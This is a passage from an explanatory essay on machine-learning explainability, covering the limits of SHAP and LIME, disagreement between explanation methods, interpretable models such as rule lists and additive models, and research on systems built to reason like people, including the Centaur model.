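The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses only income. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.10 at our applicant's $40,000 and 0.60 at the reference applicant's $50,000. Completeness requires income's share to be −0.50. Between those two incomes, the probability could rise steadily, or it could fall just above $40,000 and recover later. A small raise would help our applicant in the first case and hurt her in the second, but income's share is −0.50 in both. The proof extends this argument to any number of features by changing how the model behaves far from the applicant, which changes the shares without changing how the model behaves near her.

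The theorem applies only when some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The possible models must also include functions made of straight pieces joined together, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly.

Since the theorem concerns the worst case, the shares could still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and picked 20 test cases at random. They then varied each feature and compared the network's output with what the attribution implied. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether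 the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images. The team knew of no way to tell in advance which method would work.

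Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that drew the kind of conclusion the theorem undermines. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. A value near zero does not establish this, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

The proposed remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model directly. In one example, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for an effect of a given size. The check would catch a real effect more than 90 percent of the time and never report a false one. A bank can easily run its model 20,000 times, but an applicant usually can't run it at all. The theorem does not apply to counterfactual explanations, since producing one already involves running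 the model on the altered case.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when methods disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, or in which direction, but not when only the numbers differed, since most of them thought the numbers were not comparable. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and towards granting it under another.

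Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest takes the *k* most important features according to each of two methods and calculates what fraction they have in common:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Stricter versions also require each shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The team applied the measures to LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which are the slopes of the model's output with respect to each feature. The data included 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each, and collections of news articles and photographs.

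For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan applicants, possibly because there were more features to rank. It was worse still for the news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank. For the photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

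Krishna and colleagues suggest that more complex models are harder to approximate and so produce more disagreement between explanation methods. That can't be the whole reason, because methods can disagree even about a simple formula like the second bank's, income − 2 × debt. One method uses the gradient, which is 1 for income and −2 for debt, so it rates debt as twice as important. Another multiplies each gradient by the applicant's figure, giving 1 × 40 = 40 for income and −2 × 20 = −40 for debt, so it rates the two as equally important. The first method measures the effect of one more thousand dollars of income or debt, and the second shows how the two add up to our applicant's score of 0.

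The gradient methods in the study showed a similar split. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradients multiplied by the inputs agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise because the methods measure different things that are all called "importance".

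In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, but chose gradients multiplied by inputs in only 7 percent of the disagreements that included that method. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition.

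Of the fourteen participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. These numbers are small, but choosing by intuition is worrying even if few people do it. Someone who preferred intuitive explanations might have discarded the one that revealed the pneumonia model's strange finding about asthma, which its users needed to know. A lender could also exploit the disagreement by picking the method that makes its model look most respectable.

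### Narrow questions

The theorem and the disagreements are a problem mainly when somebody uses the answer to one question as the answer to another. Defenders of post hoc methods can reply that a partial explanation is enough if the question is narrow and the method fits it.

Debugging is the least controversial use of such explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly labeled 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A developer can see from this that the classifier will fail elsewhere, even without a complete account of how it works. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want researchers to give up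 explaining black boxes to users, accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

State and colleagues built REASONX to let users ask their own narrow questions. It works on a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, and turns each path through the tree into a set of linear constraints. Users can add constraints and leave some facts open. Our applicant could fix her income at $40,000, leave her debt open and ask what amounts of debt would lead to approval. The answer would be a range, such as anything up to $5,000.

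The answer is a set of constraints, so the applicant can add to it. She might specify that her income could rise by at most $5,000 and ask for the smallest repayment that would then be enough. The tool can also compare two versions of a model, which would help applicants check whether last year's advice still holds. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 34 explanation systems by Hoffman, which found that interactive explanations helped people most in making sense of a system but were used least.

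But the third bank does not use a decision tree, so it would have to train one to imitate its opaque model. Babic and Cohen's complaint about second models would then apply again. State and colleagues accept that their answers would depend on how faithfully the tree imitates the model. Each path in the tree can at least come with an estimate of how often the opaque model reaches the same decision on cases that follow that path. The bank could also run the opaque model on the suggested repayment before sending the letter. Babic and Cohen don't object in principle to letting people try different figures on a model, and grant that this has limited benefits.

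Someone still has to find out which questions people need answered. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems that recommended drug doses or placed students in computer science courses. They asked each person what they would do next and what information they would need to do it. From the answers, they catalogued 60 actions and 12 kinds of information. Some actions took place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. A third group was changes of mind, as when a doctor said they would trust the model more if they could see which variables it used.

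Mansi and colleagues want designers to state which action each piece of information should support and then test whether users take it. Bilodeau and colleagues came to much the same advice through mathematics when they recommended starting from a precisely defined task. The catalogue records what people said they would do, but it doesn't show whether explanations help them. All fourteen participants were professionals who would use such a system, and none spoke as a patient or student about whom it made recommendations.

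If our loan applicant suspects that the bank recorded her debt wrongly, she only needs to see the figures it used, which requires no explanation method. If she wants to dispute the rule itself, none of the three methods can show her that rule.

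## Can the system be built simple enough to follow?

If the third bank used a rule that people could read, an applicant who wanted to dispute the rule could ask to see it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use such rules whenever a decision can do serious harm. She rejects post hoc explanations for much the same reason as Babic and Cohen do.

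Rudin finds that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or number of arrests. She calls it a myth that complicated models are necessarily more accurate, but organisations put up with black boxes largely because they believe it. In 2018, a credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which predicted as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

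She also argues that complicated systems go wrong in use. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, over half the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see how the score is calculated may not know to allow for that.

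### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the records of 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. Their software, CORELS, produced this list:

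1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

These rules are the whole model. The first rule gives a yes for a 19-year-old man with no record, and the last gives a no for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

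CORELS looks for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

share of errors + 0.005 × number of rules

In CORELS, an algorithm that builds lists of rules, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts errors by at least half a percentage point. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. CORELS takes about a minute because it abandons an opening sequence of rules as soon as it can prove that no continuation would beat the best list so far. It also proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on the training data.

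The team repeated the training ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. The lists were right in 66.5 percent of test cases on average, and COMPAS in 66.0 percent. Several other methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, showed no statistically significant advantage.

The comparison with random forests is more informative than the one with COMPAS, which is opaque because it is secret rather than complex. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably follow it if its owner published it. The result shows that courts gain no accuracy from the black box. But all these methods made wrong predictions for one defendant in three, so the rule list may still not be accurate enough to use in decisions about a person's liberty.

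A readable list can still be unfair. Both COMPAS and the rule lists wrongly predicted new crimes more often for black defendants than for white ones. The lists don't mention race, so a reader can look for the cause in the factors they do mention. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records.

A points score adds up small whole numbers. Rudin prints one that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and takes one away for being 40 or older. Two further items about the person's arrests can add a point each. Software chose the items and the points, with a penalty for every item it included. The total converts into a risk by the formula

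risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total))

so a total of 1 means a 50 percent risk and a total of 2 means 73 percent.

A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt)

The second bank's formula is the special case in which both curves are straight lines. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that curves matter because the risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't show. An applicant would check her score by finding her income on one graph and her debt on another, then adding the two readings.

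A plain sum of curves could not reproduce the third bank's model. In that model, raising income from $40,000 to $50,000 adds 0.10 to the approval probability of someone who owes $5,000, but 0.20 for someone who owes $20,000. An additive model would have to add the same amount for both. Developers can include an extra term for a pair of features. *A hybrid machine learning framework for analyzing human decision making* (2019) describes work on pneumonia risk in which Lou and colleagues did this. But ten features make 45 pairs, and each pair needs its own chart.

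### Many equally good models

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 he pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

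{ f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. For example, a jagged curve might predict defaults well. Many slightly different curves would predict almost as well, and if ε is large enough, they include a smooth one through the middle of the jags. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, some model from a simpler class is about as accurate as the best complicated one.

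The argument requires that simple models can perform nearly as well as complicated ones and that many models perform about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces the second condition to noise, meaning that cases with the same features can have different outcomes. Of two 22-year-old men with two prior offences each, one may be charged again and the other not, and no model that uses only age, sex and record can predict both correctly. In noisy data, complicated models tend to fit chance patterns in the training set and do badly on new cases. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class performs nearly as well as its best member.

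The argument is much weaker for problems without noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complicated model can keep improving until it is nearly perfect. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image and language tasks for this reason. She says they have made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

That claim seems too strong. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, but noisy data may still contain a complicated pattern that a simple model would miss. The theory gives developers a good reason to try for a simple model, but they have to look to find out whether one exists.

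The Rashomon effect is also less comfortable for the people being judged than for the people building the models. In seven of the ten training runs, CORELS found essentially the list above. In the other three, it added a rule predicting a new crime for anyone aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, only the longer list would predict a new crime, though CORELS learned both lists from nearly the same records. Rudin sees the range of models as an opportunity for experts to pick the one that makes most sense to them, but the person being judged would want to know who picked it and why.

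### Deciding on one cue

Psychologists have also found that simple rules can predict well. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two options ranks higher on some measure. It checks cues one at a time, starting with the one that has proved most reliable, and stops at the first cue on which the options differ.

Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* uses the example of guessing which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. Attendance is the most reliable cue. The figures and the other two cues here are invented:

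| Cue, most reliable first | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 91% | 91% |
| Average test score | 62 | 55 |
| Pupils per teacher | 24 | 15 |

Attendance is equal, so the rule moves on to test scores. School B's scores are lower, so the rule predicts more dropouts there and stops. It never uses class size, which would lead to the opposite prediction. In a weighted sum, a big enough difference in class size could outweigh the test scores, but in take-the-best no factor lower on the list can.

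Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared such rules with multiple regression, which fits a weight to every cue. Their 20 prediction problems ranged from dropout rates to the fertility of fish. Take-the-best predicted better than regression or about as well, depending on how they set up the comparison. Ignoring information can help when past cases are few, because a method that estimates many weights from little data easily gets them wrong.

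Katsikopoulos and Canellas extend the comparison to machine learning in *Decoding human behavior with big data*. They found that complex algorithms did not consistently predict human behaviour better than simple rules of thumb, and did worse on election results, criminal profiling and bail. Their review covers simple rules in general, so it doesn't show how take-the-best compares with modern machine learning. Take-the-best also needs two options to compare. It would suit the choice between two kidney patients, but a bank with only one applicant would have to add a standard for her to meet.

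### The price in accuracy

Simple models do less well in recent comparisons on tabular data, where each case is a row of recorded features, than in Rudin's examples. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models by Elo rating, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). On one TabArena leaderboard, the strongest version of the explainable boosting machine, a popular kind of additive model, scored 1292. The top entry, an opaque neural network, scored 1569, which implies that it would beat the explainable boosting machine about five times in six.

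Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. On the same leaderboard, the best model for each dataset had on average 14.4 percent less error than the additive model. If the additive model's error were 0.200, the best model's would be about 0.171. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena scores how well a model ranks cases, so this figure doesn't show how many more people would get a wrong decision with the additive model.

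The opaque models have since improved. TabPFN-3.5 is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, so it can make predictions from a new table of past cases without further training. Its makers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives it a rating of 1866 and gives CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, 1394. CatBoost was already almost 200 points ahead of the additive model in 2025. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another such network, gives TabPFN-3.5 nearly the same rating, 1859. These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's claim about neural networks, unless the gains come mostly from datasets with little noise, and an average over 51 datasets can't show whether they do.

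Simple models also lose much more performance on some datasets than on others. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets, using a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one dataset, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.701, and an opaque ensemble of trees scored 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.358 and 0.974. But a single decision tree scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so most of the loss came from using a weighted sum. This fits Rudin's complaint that people who find a large trade-off have often tested only the crudest simple models.

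A bank can't easily predict which simple model will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train.

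All these contests use fixed data, which Rudin considers unrealistic. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. Readable models let the team find mistakes in the records and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. A contest on fixed data can't measure that benefit, though the benefit depends on having experts who will read the model and can correct the data.

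Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker law looks easier to defend on this evidence, because it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a measurement for each decision.

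*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) proposes a method meant to avoid the choice between a simple model and an opaque one. The method fits one linear formula to an opaque model's predictions for all past cases. For each new applicant, the opaque model finds similar past cases, and the method fits a second formula to correct the errors the first makes on them. The two formulas together determine the decision. This resembles LIME, except that the bank would use the formula it shows the applicant to make the decision. Over 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points behind the opaque model.

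The applicant would see exactly how her income and debt produced her score. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the feature contributions don't explain why the opaque model first grouped her with those particular borrowers. Another applicant would also get a different formula.

Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models to post hoc explanations but expect them to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine. They add that developers cannot make some of the most accurate algorithms interpretable at all, and they want lawmakers to confront this trade-off openly. Part of the difficulty is size, since nobody can keep three hundred rules in mind as they can three. Rudin herself cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once.

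She replies that a large model can still give a short explanation of each case. This works well for decision trees. A tree with about a thousand end points may need only ten yes-or-no questions to reach any of them, and an applicant has to read only those ten. It works less well for rule lists, because someone whose case falls under rule 200 also needs to know that the first 199 did not apply. And an auditor who wants to know how the system treats everyone would still have to study the whole model.

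### Images and text

People can't follow a rule list about pixels, so for images Rudin recommends building the network to follow a form of reasoning that people use with each other. Her group's network for identifying birds compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

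The network bases its decision on these comparisons, so the explanation is faithful in that respect. But the network also learns what counts as similar. It may match two throats because of a pattern people can't see, like those Ilyas and colleagues found, while a viewer assumes it matched them by colour.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, base their predictions on concepts that people have chosen and named. Given an X-ray of a knee, the first part of the model scores concepts such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second part estimates the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct the score and get a new estimate. To train the model, someone first has to label many X-rays with the concepts.

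The weakness of this design is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose the model scores bone spurs at 0.90 in most patients who have them, but at 0.91 if the X-ray comes from a clinic that treats severe cases. A doctor would read both scores as "bone spurs present", but the second part of the model can learn to treat them differently, so that its estimate depends partly on the clinic. The same could happen with race, which neural networks can detect in X-rays but radiologists can't.

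Training both parts of a concept bottleneck model together encourages leakage, because extra information in the concept scores helps the final prediction. Developers can reduce leakage by training the parts separately or by rounding each score to yes or no, but the model then loses accuracy if the chosen concepts leave out something that matters. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from information that the concepts were supposed to exclude.

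Text presents a similar choice. A model like Burrell's spam filter is easy to inspect but misses what a letter means. A bank could instead have a language model answer fixed questions about each letter, such as whether someone else will pay part of the debt, and use the answers to calculate a points score. An official could then check each answer against the letter and work out the score by hand, but couldn't see how the language model arrived at its answers.

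### Following a model and thinking like it

A readable model, like the old credit scorecard, can still judge in a way that no person would. The Broward County list uses only age, sex and prior offences, whereas a judge would also ask what the defendant had done this time. The list treats a 22-year-old with two prior offences differently from a 23-year-old with the same record. The software set that cutoff because it reduced errors, and no one decided that turning 23 should matter so much.

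Take-the-best has a better claim to be human-like, since Gigerenzer and his colleagues offer such rules as descriptions of how people decide. But *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* points out that people are much less consistent than any fixed rule. Nine radiologists who judged the same stomach ulcers on two occasions contradicted themselves about 20 percent of the time. Simple models built from experts' own decisions typically outperform those experts, and Behavioral Scientist infers that people either don't use such rules for many decisions or use them erratically. To learn whether a simple rule matches how a particular person reasons, researchers have to fit it to that person's judgments and check whether it follows the same steps as well as making the same choices.

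## Can a system be built to reason the way people do?

A hypothetical doctor has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. If only one patient has dependents, she gives it to that patient. Otherwise, she chooses the one who would gain more years of life or, if they would gain the same, the one who has waited longer. A programmer could reproduce her choices with a points score: 100 for having dependents, 10 for the greater gain in years and 1 for the longer wait. The smaller items can never add up to a larger one, so the patient she would pick always scores higher. But the program adds up all three items every time, while the doctor often stops after the first.

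The points score is an as-if model of the doctor, and her stepwise rule is a process model. Patrzyk, Link and Marewski (2017) argue in *Human-like machines* that designers of such machines should start from process models, because people judge each other by how they decide as well as what they decide. The simple rules they recommend, like take-the-best, specify where to look for information, when to stop looking and how to decide from what was found, while the points score specifies only how to decide.

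The doctor's choices can't reveal which model is right, since both predict them perfectly. Keswani and colleagues suggest several other kinds of evidence, including the information board, which hides each fact until the person asks to see it. If the doctor really follows the stepwise rule, she won't ask to see the waiting times when an earlier fact has already determined her choice.

### The case for copying people

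Keswani and colleagues claim that when the stakes are high, some people, companies and governments may refuse to let a system act for them unless it reasons as they do. They don't claim that such a system is always the best one. One of their examples is a fiduciary who manages a family's savings. She could use a tool that applies her own investment philosophy, or one that predicts her choices accurately by a method she wouldn't recognise. They expect many people in her position to trust the first more.

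Most of the evidence Keswani and colleagues cite is indirect. In one study, dermatologists trusted a melanoma-diagnosis system more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. This is a correlation, and it concerns the doctors' trust in the system, not whether the system deserved it. Keswani and colleagues also think familiar reasoning is easier to understand, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly.

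They see two obstacles to building such systems. One is that nobody can verify the explanations that many current systems give. In a method called constitutional AI, for example, developers write down principles and train a language model to criticise and revise its own answers in the light of them. The model may later cite a principle when it answers a question. But the principles shaped the model only indirectly, through training, and nobody can reliably check that the one it cites made any difference to the answer. (The reasoning that language models write out before they answer raises a similar problem.)

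The other obstacle is that a model may not make decisions the way people do, even if everyone can understand how it works. Researchers who fit a weighted sum to people's choices rarely test whether those people decide by weighing factors and adding them up, and many of the people interviewed about kidney allocation reported deciding in other ways.

### What the survey measured

The survey by Keswani and colleagues is the most direct evidence that people want human-like reasoning. A significant majority preferred it in five domains, including bail, medical allocation, moral dilemmas and military targeting. These are probably all five, since medical allocation covered two questions, one about kidneys and one about ventilators. If so, there was no significant majority for loans or job applications, which the survey also covered. For investment risk, software faults and suspicious card payments,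 participants leaned towards the system that reasons in a way foreign to humans.

Because participants had to assume equal accuracy, their answers don't show how much accuracy they would give up for human-like reasoning, which a hospital or court would need to know. The descriptions also favored the human-like system. Participants read that it mirrored "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem", while the readable system's reasoning could "feel unfamiliar or foreign".

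In the survey, 86.6 percent of respondents also said they could imagine at least one scenario in which they would prefer the human-like system. This includes anyone who would prefer it only for relationship advice, so the figure does not measure how many people prefer it in general.

Participants also rated how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in a system, once for low-stakes decisions and once for high-stakes ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, the rating for a clear explanation was 0.80 higher when the stakes were high, and the rating for correcting people's errors and biases was 0.76 higher. The rating for deciding as the participant would rose by 0.37, the smallest increase of the five. This fits poorly with the idea that people most need a machine to think like them when the stakes are high.

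The idea gets better support from a ranking exercise about kidney allocation and about self-driving cars that have to choose whom to protect in a crash. Participants generally ranked a human-like system they could not modify above a foreign one they could, although both were easy to understand. So they seem to want more than a system they can understand. But the exercise defined the human-like system as one that closely mirrors the way "you would want to make decisions", and it is hard to see why anyone would rank that low.

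### Edit each feature, then add

Cousins and colleagues address both obstacles with a model that people can read and that has roughly the form interviewees described. It compares two patients in two stages. In the first, it edits each feature, which can mean ignoring it, reducing it to a yes or no, or counting each further unit for less. In the second, it adds up the edited values and compares the totals:

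P(choose A) = σ( Σ [ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ) ] )

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for feature *i*, and σ turns the difference between the totals into a probability, which is 50 percent when the totals are equal. The software learns a separate set of editing rules from each person's choices. A rule can also depend on another feature. For example, years of life gained might count only for patients without dependents.

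This is the additive model with a curve for each feature, applied to pairs. Cousins and colleagues derive it from a few axioms about choice. The order in which the patients appear must not matter. Knowing how A compares with B, and B with C, must be enough to work out how A compares with C. The effect of changing two features together must follow from the effects of changing each alone. They prove that if someone's choices satisfy these axioms and a technical condition, the formula can represent those choices. But a person could satisfy every axiom without adding anything up, so the proof shows only that such a person chooses as if they were using the formula. The claim that they actually reason this way needs separate evidence.

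To see whether the software could recover a known process, Cousins and colleagues invented five decision-makers. One of them, DM1, gives one point to the patient with more years of life to gain, one to each patient with dependents, and one to each patient who has waited more than six years. If Patient A has more years to gain, has no dependents and has waited seven years, while Patient B has two dependents and has waited three, A scores two points and B scores one.

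| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| More years of life to gain | 1 | 0 |
| Has dependents | 0 | 1 |
| Has waited more than six years | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** |

DM1 then adds random noise to the difference, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and chooses A if the result is above zero. A leads by one point, so DM1 chooses A unless the noise is below −1, which makes the probability about 84 percent. If A had waited six years instead of seven, the patients would be tied and the probability would drop to 50 percent. If B had five dependents instead of two, the probability would not change. A weighted sum would get both cases wrong because it has to give every additional year the same value, and likewise every additional dependent.

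The software learned from DM1's choices that the first dependent matters and that waiting time starts to count after six years. It predicted 76 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 74 percent for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, and 68 percent for a decision tree. Because of the noise, even a perfect copy of DM1's rule would score well below 100 percent.

Cousins and colleagues also used real people's choices from two earlier studies. The table shows the average percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

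| | 15 participants, first study | 40 participants, second study | 5 simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Small neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

On data from real people, the two-stage model was no better than logistic regression in the first study and one point better in the second. A second version, trained with a different measure of error, did not have that one-point advantage. One reason may be that the editing rules could have little effect in these scenarios. In the first study, a patient had zero, one or two dependents, and with only three values, a cut-off differs from a straight line only in where it places the middle value.

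The case for the model therefore rests on what it reveals about each person. For participant P4, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression. It suggested that P4 largely ignored past crimes, treated one dependent almost the same as two, and considered years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. A doctor could agree or disagree with such a description of herself. But the model inferred the description entirely from P4's choices, and a two-point lead is weak evidence that P4 thinks this way. The actual decision process was known only for the simulated decision-makers. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to validate the model as an interpretation.

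The axioms also exclude the counting that some interviewees reported, because counting can go round in a circle. Suppose three patients have these rankings:

| | Years of life gained | Dependents | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Patient B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Patient C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Someone who chooses between patients by counting which one is better on more features can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, with the preferred patient better on two features out of three each time. A model that gives each patient a total can't reproduce this cycle, because A's total would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. DM5, one of five simulated decision-makers, decided purely by counting in this way, and was the only one for which the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and the neural network. Cousins and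 colleagues accept that people break axioms such as transitivity, and suggest that the model may describe how someone would ideally decide.

If a hospital used the model to allocate kidneys, its explanations would accurately describe how it decides, because doctors would read the same rules the model applies. This would avoid the problem of explanations that cannot be verified. The real-world results do not settle whether the rules also match how doctors reason.

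The method also needs many choices from each person. The first study collected about 383 usable choices per participant for four features, and the second about 330 for five. A loan officer who considers thirty facts would presumably need to make far more. Keswani and colleagues propose starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, since a reason can give the software more information than another choice would.

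### Centaur and ten million choices

Another approach is to train one large model on the choices of thousands of people across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues released such a model, with its training data, in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written accounts of 160 psychology experiments. Each account states what a participant saw and did, step by step. The data cover 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which applies the same training to much smaller models. Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the choices participants made, without correcting its errors in predicting the rest of the text.

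Centaur predicted people's choices better than both the original Llama and psychologists' existing models, even on some tasks that were not in its training data, according to the summary in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026). Helmholtz Munich, the research institute, announced Centaur in *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

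In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to conclude from human-level behaviour that a system works as people do. They apply this objection to Centaur. Because Centaur was trained to match human choices, a good match is no surprise, and many different mechanisms could produce it. A good match therefore doesn't explain how people choose, just as an aeroplane's flight doesn't explain how birds fly.

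They also tested other language models on the two-step task, a standard laboratory game in which one choice leads, with some randomness, to a second choice and perhaps a reward. These models had no special training on the task and received only information about its structure, but they fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur was reported to. Some of the differences were not statistically significant.

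This weakens the argument from Centaur's fit, though it doesn't show that Centaur's mechanism differs from people's. The other models were also language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they may share whatever human-like processes Centaur has. The experiment shows that a close fit doesn't require training on psychology experiments, but it can't identify what produces the fit.

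Brain scans don't settle the matter either. Centaur's makers tested how well its internal numbers predicted the brain activity of people reading short sentences. The correlation was on average 0.007 higher than with the original Llama, a barely statistically significant difference. Da Pelo and colleagues add that such a similarity could arise because the model and the people are responding to the same material. The *Nature* paper leaves developing a theory of cognition from Centaur to future research, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest.

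Centaur may be more useful as a benchmark for models that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts had each rated good or bad, knowing how reliable each expert was. The researchers used another language model to generate an explanation of the choices: people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. Centaur fitted them better still, scoring 72.5 against the rule's 181.7 on a measure of misfit where lower is better.

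The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In one, product A had good ratings from the experts who were right 90 and 60 percent of the time, and product B from those right 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The rule predicts B because it had more good ratings, but the participant chose A. People evidently gave the best expert some weight even without a tie. When the researchers replaced the strict sequence with a weighted average of the two considerations, the misfit fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

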